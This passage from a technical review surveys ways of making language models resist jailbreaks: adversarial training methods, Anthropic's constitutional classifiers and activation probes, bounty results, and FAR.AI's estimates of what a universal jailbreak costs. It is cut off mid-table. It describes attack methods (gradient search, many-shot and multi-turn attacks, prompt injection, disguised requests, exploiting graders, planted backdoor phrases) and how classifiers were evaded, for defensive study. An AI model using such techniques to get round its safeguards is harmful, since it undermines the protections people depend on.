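Here θ is the model's weights, A is the set of attacks considered, and a(x) is the request x as altered by attack a. The loss L is high when a safe answer is unlikely. The inner problem is to find the attack that produces the highest loss with the current weights, and the outer problem is to change the weights to reduce that loss.

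In each round of training, the software draws a batch of requests and searches for an attack on each. It then measures how the model responds and adjusts the weights to make safe answers more likely. The next round starts from the new weights, so attacks that have stopped working have little further effect on training.

If the search always found the strongest attack, a low loss would be a guarantee. Suppose L is −log P(safe answer), where P counts every safe wording. If the highest loss on a request is 0.001, then every attack in A gets a safe answer with a probability of at least 99.9%, and even the strongest attack needs about 1,000 attempts on average to get an unsafe one. In practice, the search finds a good attack but not necessarily the strongest, so the loss it reports may be too low, and a low loss can result from a weak search as well as from a robust model.

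The guarantee would also cover only the attacks in A, so defining A is the first step in the 2017 paper. For images, A can be the set of all pixel changes below a certain size, but nobody has an equally neat definition of everything a person might type.

### Searching over text

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced a test set of the same name and a training method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). During training, R2D2 uses the model's gradients to search for text that makes a chosen harmful answer likely. A single search against a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on one graphics processor, far too slow to repeat for every training example.

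R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them gradually. At each of 500 training steps, it draws 8 prompts from the pool, runs 5 more search steps on each against the current model, and trains on the results. It restarts a fifth of the pool every 50 training steps to keep the attacks varied. Running a full search for each of the 4,000 draws would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours, while the whole training run took 128.

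The training loss is the sum of three terms. The first is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful answer; this term is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 0.01 when p is 0.01. The second rewards a fixed refusal, and the third is an ordinary chat loss that preserves the model's usefulness.

The gradient search succeeded 5.9% of the time against the model trained with R2D2, which started from Mistral 7B, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 improved resistance to every attack tested, but it helped less against attacks unlike the one used in training, such as those in which another language model rewrites the prompt. *HarmBench* concludes that training may need to include several different kinds of attack.

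The R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of 10 on the conversation test MT-Bench, while Mistral's own chat version scored 6.5. *HarmBench* describes this as preserving general performance, which somewhat overstates the result. Representation rerouting lowered the score on the same test by less than a tenth of a point, but the two differences aren't directly comparable because R2D2 was compared with a separately trained chat model.

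### Searching over internal states

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the search inside the model. Text can only change one whole token at a time, whereas an attacker can adjust the numbers in an internal state gradually, so the search is much faster. For each harmful request, the training data contain a refusal and a harmful answer. If h stands for the model's internal states on the request, the two sides have these aims:

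attacker: choose δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, to make the harmful answer most likely from h + δ

model: change the weights to make the refusal most likely from h + δ

The limit ε caps the length of the disturbance δ. If ε is 6 and a search step produces a δ of length 10, the software multiplies δ by 0.6 to reduce its length to 6. The team applied separate disturbances at four layers, and only to the prompt's tokens.

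They added this method to ordinary refusal training and to a similar attack on the numbers the model receives as input. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, with attack success rates in the first five rows.

| Test | Original | Refusal training only | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Another model rewrites the prompt | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
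| Gradient search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot prompt plus gradient search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Knowledge test (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The many-shot result is encouraging because the adversarial training included no many-shot prompts, but refusal training had already removed most of the model's vulnerability to them. Among attacks that require control of only the prompt, the most effective in the table succeeded 19.7% of the time before adversarial training and 3.3% afterwards, so each success takes about six times as many attempts. The true rates may be lower, since the team suspects that many of the "successes" were grading errors.

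On Llama 2 7B, latent training also needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2 and about 36 times fewer processor-hours. It did as well as R2D2 or better on all but one measure. The original Llama 2 answered 97.6% of harmless requests, compared with 96.2% after latent training and 93.8% after R2D2.

Sheshadri and colleagues still jailbroke their Llama 3 model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult. The limit ε may partly explain why the jailbreaks worked, because a prompt can move the internal states further than any disturbance in training did. All of their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

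### Searching over conversations

Neither method trained on conversations, which were what defeated rerouting. Two methods from 2025 search for whole dialogues that end in a harmful answer.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, trained an attacking model and a target model in turns, over three rounds. The attacker writes out its reasoning before each message and has up to five turns. To train the target, the software takes a point in the conversation, tries two different replies, and continues the conversation from each to its end. The target then learns from this loss:

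( (1/η)·[change in log P(reply 1) − change in log P(reply 2)] − [R₁ − R₂] )²

R₁ and R₂ are scores for the safety and helpfulness of the two endings, and η sets how far training moves the model. If the first conversation ends with a score of 0.8 and the second with 0.2, the loss is zero when training has raised the log odds of the first reply over the second by 0.6η. Training can therefore make an early reply less likely because of how the conversation ends, even if the reply itself is harmless.

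*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used tree search, which game-playing programs also use. The search tries many continuations of a conversation, favoring moves that have led to harmful answers before and moves it has rarely tried. If 7 of 10 conversations that pass through a turn end in a harmful answer, that turn has a risk score of 0.7. The training teaches the model to prefer a safer reply at high-risk turns as well as at the final one.

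Both papers tested their models mainly on HarmBench-style lists of forbidden requests. These are some of the success rates before and after training:

| Method and target | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA, Zephyr-7B | Its own attacker | 74.5% | 23.5% |
| MTSA, Llama-2-7B | Its own attacker | 50.5% | 24.0% |
| MUSE, Llama-3-8B | Its own search | 36.0% | 1.5% |
| MUSE, Qwen2.5-7B | Its own search | 78.5% | 47.5% |
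| MUSE, Llama-3-8B | Single-turn, other languages | 80.0% | 42.5% |
| MUSE, Llama-3-8B | Single-turn, code | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| MUSE, Qwen2.5-7B | Single-turn, other languages | 75.0% | 75.5% |

MTSA's gains shrank with each round. On Zephyr, the attacker's success rate fell by 32 points in the first round, 12 in the second and 7 in the third. The training also reduced the success of two multi-turn attacks that it hadn't included, from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker still depends on hand-written templates and can't go beyond what those cover.

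MUSE worked best on Llama-3-8B, the model its search had attacked to produce the training data. It was also effective on the larger Llama-3-70B, where the attack success rate fell from 44.5% to 5.5%, but much less so on Qwen, which comes from a different developer. Different models may be vulnerable to different conversations.

The side effects are less clear. MTSA left Zephyr's MT-Bench score almost unchanged, at 6.78 compared with 6.76. Guo and colleagues report a 5.62% increase in over-refusal, but their score for wrongful refusals on another test improved from 0.283 to 0.231. On Llama-3-8B, MUSE left mathematics and knowledge scores intact but lowered MT-Bench from 7.14 to 6.71.

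*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (May 2026) reports less favorable results for MTSA and MUSE. The comparison is from an outside team, but one with a competing method, SafeEnd, to promote. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two retraining methods lowered the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 33.3% with MTSA and 30.3% with MUSE. Training took 5.5 hours for MTSA and 4.2 hours for MUSE. The average score on seven ability tests fell from 33.9 to 31.3 with MTSA and 32.1 with MUSE. MUSE also raised wrongful refusals from 9% to 28% on one test and from 8% to 17% on another.

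These results mean an attacker needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many attempts per success. At the prices used for SafeEnd, the cost of a successful 32-shot attack rises from 2.5 cents to about 6 cents.

In the SafeEnd team's comparison, MTSA left between 42% and 45% of every attack's original success rate, and MUSE between 39% and 41%, whether the attack used many shots or several turns. This uniformity is odd, because training on conversations would be expected to help more against some attacks than others. In MUSE's own tests on Llama-3-8B, the share left ranged from 0% to 95%. The SafeEnd team's figures need replication before anyone relies on them.

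### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

In 2026 OpenAI applied the same idea with far more computing power. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models and then used to harden GPT-5.6. The attacking model is mainly meant to find prompt injections, both indirect ones, hidden in material that the target model reads, and direct ones, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions.

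GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. In each exercise, it receives a goal, such as getting a defending model to leak private data, and one place where it may insert text. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them based on the results. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach. Reinforcement learning then updates both models, rewarding GPT-Red if its final attack works and the defender if it resists and finishes its original task.

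Early runs with a single defender often produced only a narrow range of attacks, so the team used many defenders with different weaknesses. Training took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning phase of recent GPT-5 models.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier red-teaming competition, while human red-teamers broke it in 13%. Some of that gap comes from being able to test drafts. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it couldn't test drafts and much better when it could.

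GPT-5.6 then trained on attacks that GPT-Red had generated. The resulting resistance varied a good deal between tests:

- GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded 0.05% of the time, or once in 2,000 attempts.
- When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 afresh in the competition scenarios, with repeated access to the model, it succeeded in under 4% of attempts. That is at least 25 attempts per success, without the other safeguards that surround a real product.
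- On attacks and types of task held out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set. An attacker with a stock of such attacks would need from about two to nine attempts per success.

The held-out attacks were a hard test because the team trained on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and held back the stronger half. Scoring errors also keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that the gains didn't come from refusing legitimate requests, but its announcement gives no figures for either claim.

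These results have limited bearing on harmful characters. Resisting an injection means recognizing whose instructions to follow, but a user who asks for a cruel character may not be contradicting anyone else's instructions. The training could help when a user tries to override a developer's instruction to stay polite, or when a web page tries to change the model's behavior. There is less reason to expect it to help when a long conversation gradually draws the character out.

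GPT-Red also trained on ordinary jailbreaks, on topics such as self-harm and biological, chemical and cyber risks. But Wallace and colleagues say it trained less on these and on multi-turn attacks, and the robustness results they report for GPT-5.6 are for prompt injection.

### How far the search reaches

The main objection to adversarial training is that it protects a model only against attacks similar to those found during training. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay on advanced AI systems, describes the general problem that a model can perform well throughout training and still behave unacceptably on some input.

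Running the same search for longer is a poor way to find an attack that still works. If 1,000 independent attacks from one search all fail, we can be 95% confident that the search's success rate is below about 0.3%. That bound doesn't cover attacks the search would never produce, which a real attacker could use.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out that adversarially trained models still fail when someone simply rewords or translates a request. They argue that training covers too few of the prompts people might write, however hard it searches around each one. MUSE's results in other languages fit this explanation.

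The rules of a search for attacks can also leave gaps. In GPT-Red's jailbreak exercises, the software rejects attacks that don't look like plausible user conversations. This keeps the training realistic, but it might exclude prompts filled with hundreds of planted examples. Attackers have no reason to make their prompts plausible.

Developers can answer the objection by improving the search for attacks. Hu and colleagues use a second language model to generate a wide variety of likely prompts and responses, then use those for adversarial training. They report substantially better robustness than earlier methods. In a smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues, models trained against an attacker that learned became more resistant to injections held out of training than models trained against a fixed attacker.

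Latent adversarial training, which searches over a model's internal states, may protect against a dangerous prompt without finding it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it on five models in which other researchers had planted a backdoor, a secret phrase that makes the model give harmful answers. They assumed that the defender knew roughly what the bad behavior looked like but didn't know the phrase. In one model, a scoring program rated the answers after the phrase at −12.9. Ordinary preference training raised the score only to −8.7, while adding latent adversarial training raised it to 2.7. The other four models also improved greatly. This is some of the best evidence that training can protect against prompts nobody has found, although a planted phrase may be easier to counter than a character learned from a vast amount of human writing.

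An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of injection that imitates the target model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6 resists 95.9%. Training largely fixed the weakness once a stronger search had found it. But GPT-5.1 had already been through substantial robustness training, which gave it little protection against this unfamiliar kind of attack.

Better search therefore seems to make attacks harder, because an attacker has to find something the developer's search missed. Few attackers could match OpenAI's computing power, but they may not need to. Wallace and colleagues note that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red never considers, and they call robustness "far from solved". A useful test would be to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 and record how many queries it needs.

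These searches can also miss harmful characters because they find only failures that raise the loss, which in these experiments mostly measures compliance with forbidden requests or hijacked instructions. To cover insults, a developer could reward the attacker for drawing them out of the model in harmless conversations, and train the model to stay polite. The scoring would then have to allow for insults in requested fiction, which is harder than recognizing a refusal.

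## Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

Adversarial training is meant to make the model itself refuse. A company can also place a separate program between the model and the user to block harmful answers that the model doesn't refuse to write. Wolf and colleagues' proof doesn't cover such a system, so how hard it is to break has to be measured. Anthropic has offered hundreds of people money to try, and has published how long they took.

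### Written rules and synthetic examples

The classifiers discussed here are language models fine-tuned to judge whether a text is harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained theirs from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules about what to allow and block. The rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them or making them on a larger scale.

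A language model without safety training generated requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team then used software to translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifiers would learn to recognize the content in many forms. A language model also generated new attacks, including long prompts and multi-turn conversations. Harmless text from contractors helped keep the classifiers from flagging too much. A developer can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new data.

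### One classifier for the prompt and one for the answer

The input classifier reads the prompt and can block it before the model replies. The output classifier reads the answer without the prompt. Because users see the answer as it is being written, this classifier estimates at every token the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold.

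For an answer of T tokens, the training loss is

loss = λ·(next-token loss) + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T

The label y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and p_t is the estimated probability, at token t, that the answer is harmful. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log p_t for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one. The next-token term, weighted by λ, is the usual language-modeling loss and stabilizes training.

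During training, the team gradually replaced each estimate with the highest one so far. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the last becomes 0.7. This matches the system in use, where a later low estimate can't restart an answer that the software has already stopped.

The output classifier should be particularly useful against many-shot prompts. Hundreds of harmful examples may lead the model to give forbidden information, but that information still has to appear in the answer, which the classifier screens without processing the examples.

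### Ten questions and 4,720 hours

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to a bounty program, and about 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on all ten. A language model graded the answers using a checklist for each question, and an answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

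None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five, and nobody answered more than six across all their reports.

The team estimates the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. At the illustrative $50 an hour used for earlier attacks, that work would cost $236,000, and it produced no universal jailbreak. The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on participants' self-reported hours.

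In most of the best reports, attackers exploited the scoring. Some asked a milder question than the one set, and others drew out very long answers that happened to cover points on the checklist. None of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking. One attack seemed to get every question answered, but it relied on a software bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this against the classifiers, though the distinction would matter little to an attacker.

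The prototype resisted thousands of hours of attack during the bounty, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have sold it.

Willison (2025) objected to the goal of a single universal jailbreak, since an attack that gets answers to only some of the questions also reveals a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert making a weapon needs reliable help at nearly every step. Their most successful participant got answers to six questions in ten, and if each of ten independent steps has a 60% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This argument is reasonable for weapons, although real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. It doesn't work for harmful characters, because a partial jailbreak is enough for a chatbot to harm a user by bullying them.

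### A usable version and a public challenge

The team then built smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with many more rules about harmless content. These classifiers cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks on chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%, so each success takes about 20 times as many attempts. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to be statistically significant. With rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the same method wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic.

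Anthropic tested this approach in public from February 3 to 10, 2025. Its announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent around 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The other two combined several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

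That universal jailbreak cost $185,000 if all the participants' time is counted at $50 an hour. But the winning team had only a week, and two days into the challenge Anthropic offered a $20,000 prize for a universal jailbreak. An attacker who knew whom to hire might pay closer to $20,000.

A real attack could be harder than the challenge was. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

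### Judging an answer together with its question

Further testing showed that using separate classifiers for prompts and answers was a weakness. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could disguise a request so that the prompt looked harmless and the answer was clearly harmful only to someone who had also read the prompt.

Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with its prompt. It checks the prompt first, then checks the whole exchange again as each batch of new tokens arrives. The existing input classifier could do this without special training, but it was larger than the old output classifier, so the new system cost about 50% more to run.

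The team ran bounties on both designs with eight questions about weapons. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Participants found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

Four of the 13 attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions, and their inventors reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did the same, and it took 100 hours. At $50 an hour, the labor would cost an average of $1,350 per successful attack on the old design and $5,000 for the one on the exchange classifier. These figures exclude the time spent by people who tried and failed.

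An exchange classifier reads text that the attacker wrote, so the attacker can try to mislead it. An output classifier is less exposed to this. Cunningham and colleagues note that a developer could use both, but they tested the exchange classifier alone to keep the system simple.

### A cascade of two classifiers

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-heavy classifier on all of them is wasteful. In a cascade, a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier, which makes the decision. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one leads only to a second check.

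In the team's version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. If the second uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half of what running the second classifier on everything would take. The total saving over the exchange classifier was larger, a factor of 5.4, because a newer model and better software had already cut the second classifier's compute to a third.

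Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the five got the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. However, according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty had missed attacks that better-equipped people could find.

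### Reading the model's own activations

The last version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe only has to multiply them by a set of learned weights and add up the results. At token t, its score and the resulting probability of harm are

z_t = W·ψ_t + b

p_t = σ(z_t) = 1/(1 + e^(−z_t))

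Here ψ_t is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and W and b are learned during training. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of −4 means about 2%.

A single odd token can produce a high score, so the team averages each score with those of the tokens just before it:

z̄_t = (1/M)·(z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)), with M = 16

If one token scores 10 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is (10 − 30)/16 = −1.25, so the exchange still counts as harmless. In deployment, the software keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

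The training data raise another problem, because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with a perfectly ordinary greeting, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for treating the greeting as harmless. The team therefore weights the loss at each token:

loss = Σ w_t·BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ), where the sum runs over all positions s

Suppose the averaged scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −4, −4 and 3. With τ = 1, the value the team used, the weights are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the loss depends almost entirely on the last point, where the probe is right. The loss is about 0.06, compared with 2.7 if all three points counted equally. If the same scores came from a harmless exchange, the loss would be about 3, because the last score would be a false alarm. The team intended this penalty because a single false alarm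 can cut off an answer.

The probe adds very little computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. That was nearly as good as the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

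Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. But a classifier that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on the internal states of single exchanges missed much of the harm in long conversations. Anthropic's new probe may do better because its training data included long attacks over several turns. However, the 7,000 exchanges came from people attacking earlier systems, so they don't test how well the probe detects attacks designed to fool it.

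In the finished system, the probe screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. A classifier score that strongly indicates harmless content can therefore outweigh a probe score that mildly indicates harm.

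### How the four systems compare

This system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, and people spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it in about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The table compares the system with its predecessors. The 95% intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate (a Poisson process).

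| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
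| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is well established. The newest system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates this at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the model.

How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran the old design, it refused 0.073% of traffic, and from that baseline the drop is about a third. The newest system also refuses slightly more than the two before it. Still, one refusal in 2,000 queries is low enough for a commercial product.

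The evidence that the newest system is harder to break is weaker than it looks from the rates alone. Attackers found about a quarter as many vulnerabilities per query in it as in the oldest system, but the two intervals overlap for most of their length. The two systems had 14 vulnerabilities in total, and the newest received 22% of their combined queries. If both were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15% chance of finding no more than one of the 14 in the newest system. The uncertainty is larger than this calculation implies, because attackers build on their earlier attempts, so the queries aren't independent.

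The team also changed the bounties for the two latest systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample questions with their checklists, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably helped attackers, so the newest system may be better than its rate suggests. But the team also cut the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting them.

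Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the fastest high-risk attack on the newest system took 30 hours, longer than the fastest on any other system. This is weak evidence that the newest system is stronger, because it had only one such attack. The fastest of 13 attacks would usually take less time than a single attack, even if the systems were equally strong.

Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, which gives a rough minimum for the cost of finding one. If people like them needed fewer than about 580 hours on average, they would have had at most a 5% chance of finding none in that time. At $50 an hour, the minimum is about $29,000, many times the 21 cents for a long many-shot prompt or the $24 for a successful conversation with Cygnet. But this minimum applies only to people like the bounty participants. The same reasoning would have given a reassuring minimum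 for the two-stage cascade, which outside experts then broke.

### The capability that attackers lose

A successful attack can leave the attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks that disguised both the request and the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

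Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The first attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

The loss matters most to someone who needs a long series of correct answers and can't check them. If a project depends on ten independent answers, each as hard as these questions, the chance that all ten are right is about 5% at the model's normal accuracy. It falls to about 1 in 1,250 at 49% accuracy and 1 in 80,000 at 32.3%. Real projects involve easier questions too, and an expert could catch some of the errors, so the true loss is probably smaller. The bounties' scoring already accounts for some of the loss by requiring at least half the normal detail.

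Cunningham and colleagues are more worried by the difference between the two attacks. One preserves much more of the model's ability than the other, so attackers can probably find a third that preserves still more. The loss of ability also gives little protection against harmful characters, because a model doesn't need graduate-level science to insult someone.

### Later versions in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic extended the combination of probe and classifier to cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with the same weights. Fable is for the public and has classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, while vetted partners get Mythos with the relevant safeguards lifted. On most interfaces, Fable's flagged requests go to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused, which makes false alarms less annoying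 to honest users.

A public bounty on very similar safeguards, fitted to Opus 4.8, drew about 100,000 attempts, or on the order of 1,000 hours of work. It produced two jailbreaks for single tasks and no universal one. Participants couldn't automate their attacks or go back a step after being blocked, but a real attacker might be able to do both. In a separate test, an automated attacker that could go back completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks when using Fable and 57% when using Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

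Anthropic claims only that it expects the classifiers to hold up "for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had made partial progress within days. Five experts working ten hours a day for five days would cost $12,500 at $50 an hour, or $50,000 at a more realistic $200. Either sum would deter most individuals but not a well-funded criminal group. Anthropic plans to update its defenses quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public, but that helps less against a jailbreak that its inventors keep secret.

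The company's gains in robustness also came with more false alarms. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests. On a later page, Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", meaning that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. There it also proposes scoring a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

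The latest of these documents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, appeared in September. It reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. That is a weaker claim than finding no universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak must be easy to find as well as powerful to be rated critical. One that worked on everything but took months of specialist effort to find might not qualify.

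### The model behind the classifier

A classifier can block an answer without changing the model's willingness to give it. Fable and Mythos show this because their weights are identical. In a test of building attacks against the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 gained the ability to run its own code in more than half of the 41 test environments. Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns, during which the model had presumably been working on the attack.

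Anthropic presents this separation as a strength. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 in June, the company replied that getting past the model's own refusals does not turn off the classifiers, SecurityWeek reported. That is true, and it makes forbidden information harder to get. The separation also means that someone may be able to bring out a harmful character while every classifier is working properly, as long as the character avoids the subjects the classifiers cover.

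In the September system card's tests without the production classifiers, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic says that its system prompt and other production safeguards partly offset such lapses. But a classifier for biological weapons or hacking isn't designed to flag an extremist speech that mentions neither.

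The same method might work for harmful characters if a developer wrote suitable rules. Sharma and colleagues suggest that new rules could cover other dangers, including misaligned behavior by the model. An exchange classifier would work better here than one that reads only answers, because it also reads the prompt, which would show whether the user had asked for an insult in a play or for advice on buying a guitar. A probe might also help, perhaps one that measures a model's position on Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis.

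False alarms would probably be a bigger problem for a classifier that screens for harmful characters than for one that screens for weapons. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent, but many want a rude joke, a cruel villain or blunt criticism of their writing. The published bounties offered rewards only for answers about weapons and for completed hacking tasks, so they provide no estimate of how many examples it would take to make a guarded model insult its user.

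## What outside testers have had to spend

Anthropic organized most of the published attacks on its own classifiers, so the results can't show how its models compare with those of other companies. Two outside groups have attacked models from several developers. The nonprofit FAR.AI reports its results in dollars, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports hours of expert work. Both mainly look for universal jailbreaks that get models to provide dangerous information, but AISI's figures also give some idea of how much less effort it takes to bring out other kinds of harmful behavior.

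### How FAR.AI calculates a price

In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues attacked four developers' flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half the requests ask for specific technical content without stating a purpose, and the other half make the harmful purpose clear.

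A program generated 1,000 candidate jailbreaks by randomly combining known techniques, and one experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. Testing every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in three rounds. To count as universal in a domain, a candidate had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests, then at least 12 of 24 new ones, and finally at least 54 of all 72.

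The price estimate imagines an attacker who goes through random candidates one at a time, giving each a short screening test and confirming only those that pass. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

cost = c × [8 + s·(103 − 8)] × (N/W) × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the share of candidates that pass the 8-request screen. Confirming a candidate takes 103 requests in total, which gives a jailbreak that works 85% of the time an 80% chance of passing and one that works 75% of the time a 5% chance. N is the number of candidates and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker tries N/W candidates, on average, before finding one that works. R is at least 1 and raises the price when the successful candidates are minor variants of the same idea.

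Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of the candidates pass the screen, one in 60 is universal, and the successes are all distinct. Each candidate takes 8 + 9.5 = 17.5 attempts on average, so the price is 17.5 × 60 × $0.05 = $52.50. Without the screen, it would be 103 × 60 × $0.05 = $309.

### Two models that broke and two that held

These are the team's estimates for finding one universal jailbreak by random search:

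| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
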